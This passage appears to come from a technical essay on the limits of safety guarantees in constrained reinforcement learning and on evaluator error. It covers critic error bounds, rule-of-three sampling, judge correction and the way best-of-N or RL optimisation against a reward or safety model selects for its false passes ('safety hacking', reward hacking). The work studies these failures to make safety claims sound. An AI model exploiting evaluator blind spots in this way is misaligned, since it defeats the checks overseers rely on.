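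These are good results, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't report a measurement of D, which the theorem's bound depends on. The appendix gives the cost discount as 0.995, so the theorem allows an added cost of up to 400D. For the theorem to guarantee an added cost of at most 1 on a task with a budget of 10, D would have to be at most 0.0025, which is one part in 80,000 of the range of possible totals (0 to 200).

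They also do not specify whether the plotted costs are discounted. If the costs are undiscounted, staying within the budget is a stronger result than the theorem guarantees, because discounting can only reduce a total. If they are discounted, a violation at step 500 counts only about 8% as much as one at the start.

Exploration complicates the claim of safety during training. The appendix extends the bound to a policy that follows the shield but sometimes takes an arbitrary action. With g = 0.995, taking arbitrary actions on 1% of steps raises the permitted cost by as much as 134, out of a possible 200. The experiments instead added a small random change to every action, which fits the appendix's description only if close to 100% of actions count as arbitrary.

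### Whether the critic's error will vanish

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write in the abstract of *PROSH* that its guarantee rests on "mild, practically achievable assumptions". To support this, they list three cases in which they expect D to approach zero.

One is Q-learning with a table, which stores a separate estimate for every state and action. With enough exploration, a classical theorem guarantees that the estimates converge to the true values. But the six tasks have continuous states and actions, which no table could list in full, and ProSh used neural networks.

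For neural networks, the paper relies on results about very large networks that fit their training data perfectly and whose weights stay close to their initial values. It does not show that ProSh's critic, which had layers of 400 and 300 units, met these conditions. One of the two papers it cites here addresses a different problem, learning representations for a special class of decision processes.

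The remaining case is learning from a fixed batch of n examples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At that rate, reducing D from 0.5 to 0.0025 would take 40,000 times as much data. Such rates also normally apply to the average error over the data distribution, whereas D is the maximum error over all states and actions. ProSh trains its critic to minimise average squared error on recorded steps. A well-behaved agent rarely visits dangerous states, so the critic has little data on the states where its mistakes could matter most. ProSh partly addresses this by letting the backup policy take over during some training episodes, which gives the critic more varied data.

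Even a proof that D eventually vanishes would not establish safety during training, because the bound depends on the critic's current error. For future work, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy and protects the early stages of training.

There is also reason to expect the critic to underestimate costs, which is the dangerous direction. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too low. For example, if two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate averages 9.5. A method that seeks the lowest-cost action will therefore tend to underestimate costs even if the individual errors average zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*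 (2026) identifies such underestimates as a key cause of constraint violations during training.

ProSh's critic consists of two networks, and its training target gives 75% of the weight to the lower of their estimates and 25% to their average. The standard method it adapts uses only the lower estimate, which guards against optimism about rewards but biases the critic toward optimism about costs. Including the average reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

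### Constrained Policy Optimization

An older and widely used method has a bound that grows even faster with the horizon. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, improve a policy through a series of small updates. Before each one, their method (CPO) predicts the new policy's cost from cost advantages, which measure how much more an action costs than the old policy's average in the same state. The prediction uses the states that the old policy visited, although the new policy may visit others. The theorem limits the resulting mistake:

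expected total cost ≤ budget + √(2k) × g × a/(1 − g)².

Here k is the permitted size of the update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and a is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The factor 1/(1 − g) appears twice because small changes in behaviour add up to larger changes in the states visited, and the costs in those states also add up.

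With g = 0.99, k = 0.01 and a = 0.1, the bound adds 140 to the budget, which is more than 100, the highest total possible when each step costs at most 1. Reducing the added cost to 10 would require updates about 200 times smaller by the same measure. Achiam and colleagues derived an update with a stronger guarantee, but found that its steps would be too small in practice, so they proposed CPO as an approximation that allows larger ones. For agents judged on their average cost per step over unlimited time, g is effectively 1 and the bound is infinite, so *ACPO* (2023) derives separate bounds for that setting.

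CPO's bound contains no term for the critic's error, because it treats the cost advantages as known. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the method to limit more than the average cost, notes that neither its own bounds nor CPO's include the error from estimating advantages. If every estimated advantage could be wrong by 0.05, the predicted total could be wrong by 0.05/(1 − g), or 5 when g = 0.99.

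ProSh's theorem accounts for errors in the critic, while CPO's assumes that the critic is right and bounds the effect of the change in visited states. In ProSh's experiments, CPO broke the cost limit on all six tasks. This is consistent with CPO's theorem, which permits violations much larger than the budget when g is close to 1.

### A fixed margin for error

Another approach is to plan for less than the permitted cost and require the evaluator's errors to be no larger than the difference. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a model to imitate recorded behaviour without new interaction with the environment. They discard recordings that went over budget and relabel the rest as if each had started with the full budget, so the model can learn from cautious behaviour as well as behaviour close to the limit. With a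 budget of 10, a recording that cost 6 would be relabelled as starting with 10 left and ending with 4.

The theorem assumes that the model's cost predictions are wrong by at most σ per step on average. Over H steps, the errors can add up to σH, which must be smaller than a margin m. H plays the same role as 1/(1 − g). An average error of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps.

The theorem states that the expected cost is at most the budget minus (m − σH). Its assumptions do not support this. They require the planned cost to be below the budget by only m/2, so the most that follows is

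expected total cost ≤ budget − m/2 + σH.

Suppose the budget is 10, the margin is 4, and the agent plans a cost of 8 over 1,000 steps. If every step costs 0.003 more than predicted, σH is 3, which is within the margin as required. The theorem's upper bound on the expected cost is 9, but the actual cost is 11. The agent stays within its budget only if the errors total at most half the margin.

Su and colleagues also give a formula for the probability of staying within the budget, but it is very weak over long horizons. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, no prediction error and a margin as large as the budget of 10, it guarantees only a 5% chance of staying within the budget.

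σ is also difficult to measure, because the model outputs actions, not costs. The theorem refers to the model's "implicit" cost predictions, which nobody can compare directly with the actual costs. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail in states unlike those in the training data.

In the experiments, the method met the cost limit on 35 of 38 tasks, averaged over three limits, three seeds and 20 episodes. On one of the failed tasks, in which a car has to drive in circles, the average cost was 2.14 times the limit. The evidence that the method usually works comes from running it, and the theorem would not have predicted which tasks would fail.

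### A barrier function with an explicit error

Barrier functions can avoid the amplification over long horizons. They identify a set of safe states and the actions that keep the system inside it, rather than estimating a total cost. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to score each action in each state, where a score of zero or less means the action is safe. A filter then chooses the best action with an acceptable score.

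One version learns from an expert controller that is known to be safe from some starting points. He and colleagues prove that if the learned function satisfies its defining conditions to within ε, tightening every limit by 2ε/(1 − β) keeps the system safe. This formula resembles ProSh's, but here β is a measure of how strongly the expert's action pulls the system back when its score has drifted above zero, not a discount factor. With β = 0.1, each step removes 90% of the drift and adds at most 2ε, so little error accumulates.

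He and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that has to avoid obstacles and keep its speed between 0 and 1. They found ε = 0.083 and used β = 0.1, which requires a margin of 0.184. They had tightened the limits by 0.2, so the theorem gives a useful result with the reported numbers. However, this tightening leaves only speeds between 0.2 and 0.8. If ε stayed the same, a β above about 0.67 would require a margin of more than 0.5 and leave no permitted speed.

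The weak point is the value of ε. He and colleagues checked the conditions at the training samples and argued statistically that they hold elsewhere with high confidence, but this cannot rule out a larger error at an unsampled point.

The main statistical comparison by He and colleagues tested a different version, which learns the barrier function by reinforcement learning and needs no expert. They explain that this version has no formal guarantee, because β is 1 and the learning error could be unbounded. From 141 random starting points, a controller that ignored obstacles met all the constraints 58% of the time without the filter and 100% of the time with it. For another controller, trained without safety constraints, the filter raised the rate from 71% to 96%, leaving five failures. The version covered by the theorem was tested in a smaller demonstration, where it avoided the obstacles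 from every starting point shown except one outside its learned safe set.

### If the bounds are loose

Researchers can reply that worst-case bounds are supposed to be pessimistic. The one-state agent reaches ProSh's limit only because the critic's error is as large as possible at every step and the agent always chooses the action that exploits it. In ordinary use, some errors are small, some cancel, and some concern actions the agent has no reason to take, so the actual cost could be 5 even when the bound is 200.

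*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of a loose bound. The method draws many possible models of the environment and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. A theorem gives a number of models that is enough for at least one to be close to the truth. This number depends exponentially on B, a limit on how far the environment may differ from the developer's initial model. For a system with four state variables, a 5% failure probability and a value of 1 for the formula's remaining term, raising B from 2 to 3 increases the number from about 490,000 to 11 billion. In practice, Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough to obtain safe policies, and they tested the method on a real robot.

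This reply is right about how such systems usually behave, but it relies on a different kind of evidence. A bridge's load rating is useful because the bridge can carry at least that much. A cost bound of 200 on a task where the maximum cost is 200 rules nothing out, and we know that a system did better only from running it. For ProSh, the evidence for safety comes from the experiments, and the theorem explains why a more accurate critic should help.

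Three successful training runs on a task rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63% per run. They are also weak evidence about other robots, other hazards or longer training. A theorem could have covered those untested conditions, but only for a developer who knew D under them. The developer cannot infer D from low measured costs, because the critic may have large errors in states the agent has not visited.

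The critic's errors are also more harmful than random noise. ProSh trains its main policy through the shield, so training will tend to favour high-reward actions whose costs the critic underestimates. The favourable pattern of errors in one experiment might therefore not hold under longer or stronger optimisation.

The theorem could be more useful in a small, fully known environment, where a developer can compute the true lowest costs and compare them with the critic's estimates. But as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, linear programming can then find the best policy within the budget directly, so the developer doesn't need a learned critic.

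## Estimating the evaluator's error in practice

A developer who wants to use any of these bounds has to put a number on the evaluator's error. That is difficult for a critic like ProSh's, because the true lowest cost is itself unknown. It is easier for an evaluator that judges finished replies, because people can label a sample of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the distribution. The bound in the running case concerns the assistant's replies to the prompts users will send, so the sample should consist of such replies if possible.
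2. Draw outputs at random, leaving out any that helped to train the evaluator or set its threshold.
3. Have people label each output by the intended standard, without seeing the evaluator's verdict.
4. Count false passes (harmful outputs that the evaluator passed) separately from false alarms (harmless outputs that it flagged).
5. Report both counts, the sample size and a confidence interval for each rate.

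False passes and false alarms should be counted separately because only false passes weaken a safety claim. An evaluator that makes ten mistakes on 1,000 replies is 99% accurate whichever kind they are. But if all ten are false alarms, the developer can be 95% confident that false passes make up at most 0.3% of replies, compared with at most 1.7% if all ten are false passes.

### The rule of three

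The 0.3% comes from a short calculation. Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes a fraction p of all replies. The probability that n independent replies include no false pass is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The same calculation showed that HC-RLHF's 30 successful trials could rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

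In the running case, the evaluator matched all 1,000 labels, so its rate of false passes on the reference policy's replies is at most 0.3%. If the developer had not optimised anything against the evaluator, the assistant would write the same replies as the reference policy, and e would be at most 0.3% too. At most 1% + 0.3% = 1.3% of replies would then be harmful. The safety test and the labelled sample each have up to a 5% chance of giving a limit that is too low, so we can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

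| False passes among 1,000 labelled replies | Upper limit on their rate (95%) | Limit on harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 1.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 2.69% |

The limits in the table come from the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit the rule of three approximates when there are no errors. The textbook formula assumes a normally distributed estimate and gives an interval of zero width when a sample contains no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that this formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail data, but this interval is also approximate. With no errors in 1,000, its one-sided limit is 0.27%, compared with 0.30% for the exact interval, so the exact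 interval is the more cautious choice for a safety claim. Hoeffding's inequality is too cautious, giving a limit of 3.9% for the same sample. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) bases a certification scheme on it and warns that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough as a result.

Small samples often contain no failures just by chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass the 313-prompt StrongREJECT test without a single failure 73% of the time. Finding no failures in 520 prompts shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%. By the same arithmetic, 45 episodes without a failure in a safe reinforcement learning example from *CORE-RL* (2026) show, at 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time.

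These figures assume independent draws. If the 1,000 replies were ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and the evaluator tended to be right or wrong on all ten together, the sample would provide little more information than 100 independent replies. The limit would then be close to 3%.

The 0.3% is also a share of all replies, so it is little help in estimating the miss rate q, the share of harmful replies that the evaluator passes. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 labelled replies were harmful and the evaluator flagged them all. Then q could be as high as 26%. With only five harmful replies, it could be 45%, and with none, the sample would contain no information about q. To estimate q, a developer should label a sample with many harmful replies. If the evaluator flags 300 out of 300, q is at most 1% for harmful replies of that kind.

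The extra effort is useful if the assistant writes harmful replies more often than the reference policy does. The share of false passes then rises even if the evaluator recognises each kind of reply as well as before. A limit on q still holds in that case, and a q of 26% would keep harmful replies below 1%/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35%.

### Why no sample bounds the worst-case error

The 2e bound and ProSh's theorem require a limit on the largest error over all inputs, which no finite sample can provide by itself. An evaluator that is as wrong as possible on one input outside the sample, and perfect everywhere else, would produce the same results on the sample as a perfect evaluator. Random sampling can bound how often large errors occur, but not how large they are.

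If the reference policy writes a dangerous reply once in a million replies, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. Checking every possible reply is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows more than 10^469 sequences of 100 fragments.

A developer can bound the worst case by adding an assumption about how the error behaves between the checked points. The usual one is smoothness. Suppose the gap between the evaluator's score and the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and every possible input lies within a distance r of a checked one. Then

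worst-case error ≤ largest gap in the sample + L × r.

If the largest measured gap is 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the worst-case error is at most 0.07. This method can work for a robot with a few state variables, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, and distance means the largest difference in any variable, r = 0.1 requires 5 points for one variable, 25 for two and about 10 million for ten.

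The assumption is doubtful for text. Adding the word "not" to a sentence about which chemicals are safe to mix can make good advice dangerous. The gap stays small only if the evaluator's score changes as sharply as the true score, which a developer cannot know without checking.

Proof can replace some of the sampling when the evaluator is a program with known rules. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion runs, which would take about three billion runs without a failure to establish by sampling alone. If a proof covers every input except a group that occurs less than once in a billion runs, no sampling is necessary. Nobody has a comparable proof for a reward model's judgement of harm, because the standard it is meant to apply has no formal definition.

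### Errors in the reference labels

The running case assumes that the 1,000 labels are correct, but people disagree about many replies. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which the language model GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. If two people give opposite verdicts on 20% of replies, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Disagreement may be rarer when people judge whether a reply is harmful, but a developer has to measure it, most simply by having two people label part of the sample independently.

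Label errors add another term to the bound. A harmful reply that the evaluator passes either has a correct label, and so counts as a false pass, or has a label that wrongly calls it harmless. So

share of replies that are harmful ≤ share flagged + share of false passes by the labels + share that the labels wrongly call harmless.

Suppose experts re-examine 300 randomly chosen replies and find no harm that the original annotators missed. By the rule of three, the new term is at most 1%. The limit in the running case rises from 1.3% to 2.3%, and the joint confidence falls to 85%. Label quality then contributes more to the bound than the evaluator's measured error does.

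Perfect agreement with the test labels can even be a bad sign, because a reward or cost model trained on labels from the same annotators may have learned their mistakes. The problem is more obvious when the reference labels come from another model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The judge belonged to the same model family as every other model in the study. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model.

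### Correcting a judge's reported rate

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and report the share of replies it accepts. This share is biased if the judge makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct replies that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect replies that it rejects:

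true share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and half of a model's replies are correct. The judge will rightly accept 45% of all replies and wrongly accept another 15%, so the reported rate will be 60%. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5, which is the true share. With this judge, the uncorrected rate is too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones, so it makes weak and strong models look more alike.

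Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, and the interval has to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues simulated the judge just described with 1,000 test replies and 200 labelled ones. Their 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, whereas intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true share. They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often each of six models won its comparisons. The correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

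With an interval that wide, the judge may not be worth using. With 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect replies, and an unlimited number of judged replies, the corrected estimate in the example has a margin of about 9 points. If the developer had ignored the judge and had people label 200 random replies, the margin would have been 7 points. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be to help. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of the replies are correct. If only 1% of the replies are harmful, both must exceed 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

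When harm is rare, the corrected figure is also sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. Suppose an evaluator flags 1% of replies and catches 90% of harmful ones. The corrected figure is 1.1% if the evaluator never flags a harmless reply, but zero if it flags 1% of them. If it flags none of 1,000 replies labelled harmless, its false-alarm rate is at most 0.3%, which still leaves a corrected figure between about 0.8% and 1.1%. Ignoring false alarms, as the running case does, gives the highest figure and is therefore the cautious choice for a safety bound.

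The correction stays valid when the share of correct replies changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Some alternatives lack this property, including a popular method that adds the judge's average error on labelled replies to its average score on new ones. But a judge's accuracy may differ between kinds of reply, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows error rates to vary across groups of outputs. Optimisation against the judge can shift replies toward the kinds it judges least accurately, and then a correction based on the old replies no longer applies.

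### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many true labels a judge can save. They consider unbiased methods that collect a judge's scores on many outputs and use true labels on a small random subset to remove the judge's bias. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true scores, each label used this way is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. They also show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, these methods can save at most half of the labels, even with unlimited judge scores.

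The condition is easy to meet in safety work. If 99% of an assistant's replies are harmless, the limit applies to an evaluator that gives the right verdict 98% of the time. It also applies to an evaluator that passes every reply, which saves no labels. A more general version of the theorem implies that cutting the number of labels to a tenth would require an evaluator that is wrong on at most 0.2% of this assistant's replies.

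Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by 15 points. Because it can overstate one model's score and understate another's, its ranking of the two is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving stayed below half except when the strongest judges assessed a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The judges date from 2024, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it assesses, so it still applies when both improve.

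There are ways around the limit. Checking a reply may be much easier than writing it, and a developer may have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. The developer can also label the most informative examples instead of a random subset. For rare harm, though, an evaluator must already be very accurate to reduce the number of labels needed, and establishing that accuracy also requires labels.

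### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which they can do without collecting labels themselves. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics, safety and two other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

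Malik and colleagues tested reward models using best-of-N. They had one language model write 16 replies to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick one. Reward models with higher benchmark scores generally picked better replies, which is the correlation of 0.87 mentioned earlier.

The benchmark was much less informative about RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Some of the worst reward models had low scores, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

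Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker connection. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models that had a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and used another reward model, left out of training, as a stand-in for the true score. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy on examples from the training set and the improvement in true score was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the improvement markedly less well.

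They explain this by dividing errors according to their effect on training. Overrating a bad reply is harmful. An error on a reply that scores below the policy's current average is usually benign, because training makes that reply less likely anyway. Underrating a mediocre reply can help if the policy writes mediocre replies much more often than excellent ones, because training on the true score can then keep the policy producing mediocre replies, while a low score discourages them. Shang and colleagues designed a version of ranking accuracy that ignores mistakes among low-scoring replies. It usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

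According to one of their theorems, errors on replies that the initial policy almost never writes are also benign, but only for a limited amount of training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that rare exploits stay harmless after that, because the probability below which a reply counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially as training continues.

A reward model can also rank every pair of replies correctly and still make training slow. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens when the model gives similar scores to the replies the policy tends to write, because the policy learns from the differences. The minimum time to achieve a given improvement is proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum tenfold.

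They tested this with a reward model that ranked replies in the same order as the true score but compressed the differences between scores. They compared it with reward models trained on different mixtures of replies, two of which appear below.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own replies | Accuracy on replies from a standard dataset | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own replies | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
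| Trained only on the standard dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed true score | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Training on the compressed score raised the true score more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the uncompressed true score. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where the true score levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

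The table also shows why the procedure starts by choosing a distribution. A developer who compared the two trained reward models on the standard dataset would prefer the one that is less accurate on the policy's own replies. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Slow training makes a system less useful but does not by itself make it unsafe. A safety bound is harder to support with a benchmark score, because the score measures a different quantity on different replies. The top reward model on RewardBench 2 scored 96.7% on the safety prompts, which is about 15 mistakes on 450 prompts. Sampling error alone means the true error rate could be as high as 5.1%. Even an exact rate could not replace e in the running case, because it would describe choices between four replies, most of them from other language models.

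### An audit of robot verifiers

Robotics has a similar problem with agreement rates. Wan and colleagues identify three things that these rates leave out, including who was wrong when the verifier and the human disagreed. Studies rarely report the human error rate, although verifiers also fail on easy cases. For example, some leading multimodal models judged a failed attempt to open a drawer to be a success.

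Agreement rates also usually come without a confidence interval, and the samples range from a hundred video clips to a few thousand recorded attempts. An agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 clips and 1 point with 3,000 attempts. In one tool that does report false positives, a rule for detecting unsafe behaviour triggered in 2 of 50 runs with no attack. That is a measured rate of 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

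The remaining omission is the kind of behaviour the verifier was tested on. GE-Sim 2.0 generates video of what a robot would do. Its developers tested the same verifier on generated video and on real recordings of the same tasks, and the verifier's accuracy differed by eight points. They attribute the gap to visual flaws in the generated video, since the tasks were equally difficult.

Wan and colleagues then audited 13 resources that researchers use to test verifiers or compare robot policies. They checked whether anyone had measured the verifier's error on the kind of data it is applied to, and found that someone had for 11 of them. The other two, WorldEval and WorldGym, rank policies by having a vision-language model judge generated video. Nobody had measured that judge's error on generated video, so a high score could reflect the policy's skill, a mistake by the judge, or a video in which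 the robot succeeds at something it would fail to do in reality.

To make such claims easier to check, Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the number of independent trials, the two types of error with their label counts, the source of the behaviour, and how often two annotators agree. Researchers already have most of these figures in their data. But 11 passes out of 13 is less reassuring for verifiers that serve as training rewards, because only GE-Sim 2.0 provides evidence about that use, and every agreement rate in the survey comes from behaviour that was not learned by optimising against the verifier.

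## Correcting the error for optimisation against the evaluator

The limit of 1.3% in the running case would hold if the assistant wrote the same replies as the reference policy. But the developer optimised the assistant for high scores, and a reply can score highly either because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Selecting for high scores therefore also selects for overrating. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

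As with a critic's cost estimates, the problem arises even if the evaluator has no overall bias. Suppose 25 replies are equally good, and the evaluator's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The errors average out across the 25 replies, but the highest score is too high by about 0.2 on average. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of replies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes the standard result that the largest of N such errors averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. For 10,000 replies, that is about 4.3 standard deviations, or 0.43. If the errors have heavier tails, the overestimate can grow much faster.

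### The change-of-distribution inequality

The correction depends on how much more often the new policy produces each output. Let w(y) be the probability of output y under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and let d(y) be the size of the evaluator's error on y. An average over the new policy's outputs is the same as an average over the reference policy's outputs in which each output counts w(y) times. So

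expected error under the new policy = average of w × d under the reference policy.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. This gives

expected error under the new policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error under the reference policy),

where C is the average of w² under the reference policy. This is the coverage coefficient in full. It also equals the average of w over the new policy's own outputs. If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If the new policy never produces half of the reference policy's outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, C is 2. The idea comes from research on learning a policy from a fixed dataset, where, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, explain, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the best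 policy's choices.

In the earlier example with 1,000 options, C is 1,000 and the inequality gives a bound of √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which equals the evaluator's error on the system's choices. In general, the two sides are equal when the new policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to the evaluator's error on it.

If the new policy produces something that the reference policy never does, C is infinite and the inequality gives no limit. This helps to explain two results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but no single level of error is low enough for every distribution. The rarer the replies that optimisation can reach, the smaller the error has to be.

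A simpler inequality applies if no output becomes more than B times likelier. Then w is at most B everywhere, and

expected error under the new policy ≤ B × expected error under the reference policy.

This requires a limit on the largest ratio, which can be much greater than C. When such a limit is available and errors are rare, the result is often much tighter.

### Best-of-N in the running case

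Suppose the developer in the running case optimised the assistant using best-of-25 sampling from the reference policy.

Best-of-25 can return a particular reply only if that reply is among the 25 draws. The probability of this is at most 25 times the probability of getting the reply in a single draw, so best-of-25 makes no reply more than 25 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding limit, a factor of N, for every N. The limit holds however the assistant chooses among the draws, so the developer can apply it without knowing anything about the scores.

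The labelled sample limited false passes to 0.3% of the reference policy's replies. They therefore make up at most 25 × 0.3% = 7.5% of the assistant's replies, and

share of replies that are harmful ≤ 1% + 7.5% = 8.5%.

The joint confidence is still at least 90%. The probability that at least one of the 25 draws is a false pass is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^25, or 7.2%, which is a slightly better limit.

The square-root inequality gives a much weaker bound here. The evaluator is either right or wrong about each reply, so its error is 0 or 1, and its mean squared error is also 0.3%. With C at most 25, false passes could make up to √(25 × 0.003), or about 27%, of the assistant's replies. The bound is looser because a coverage coefficient of 25 also allows a policy that makes false passes about 90 times more likely, which best-of-25 cannot do.

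| N | Limit on harmful replies from the probability of drawing a false pass | Limit from N × 0.3% | Limit from the square-root inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 25 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 27% | 31% | 56% |
| 330 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With the simple formula, the guarantee becomes vacuous at N = 330, because 330 × 0.3% is 99%. With the more exact version, it becomes vacuous at about N = 1,540. A developer who needs to keep harmful replies below 5% would have to stop much earlier, at N = 13.

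The worst case can occur. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that filter replies with a safety model and then return the remaining reply with the highest reward. They construct an example in which an unsafe reply passes the filter and has a higher reward than every other reply. If each draw produces this reply with probability p, the system returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of draws. However small the evaluator's average error is, an N of a few times 1/p makes the unsafe reply almost certain.

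The rule of three rests on the same formula, but the developer labels 1,000 replies once, while best-of-1,000 repeats the search for every prompt.

Wachi and colleagues also measured the effect with real models. For each of 714 prompts intended to elicit harmful replies, they drew 256 replies from a Qwen language model. They filtered the replies with the safety model Llama Guard and treated a separate classifier's verdicts as correct. When a reward model called Beaver ranked the replies that passed, the share of returned replies that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When another reward model, Skywork, ranked the same replies, the share fell to 6.8%.

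A limit of N times the starting rate would have exceeded 100% at N = 11, so it was extremely loose in both cases. The results differed because the two reward models ranked replies differently. At N = 256, an unsafe reply was chosen over at least one safe alternative 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% of the time with Skywork. The correction has to allow for a reward model that gives higher scores to the filter's mistakes, because an error rate on the reference policy doesn't measure this tendency.

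### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no N to limit how much likelier a reply can become. The standard penalty for moving away from the reference policy does limit this, but the limit can be enormous. Suppose scores run from 0 to R and the penalty has strength β. The policy that maximises the penalised score multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. No reply can therefore become more than e^(R/β) times likelier, a fact that Huang, Li and colleagues use.

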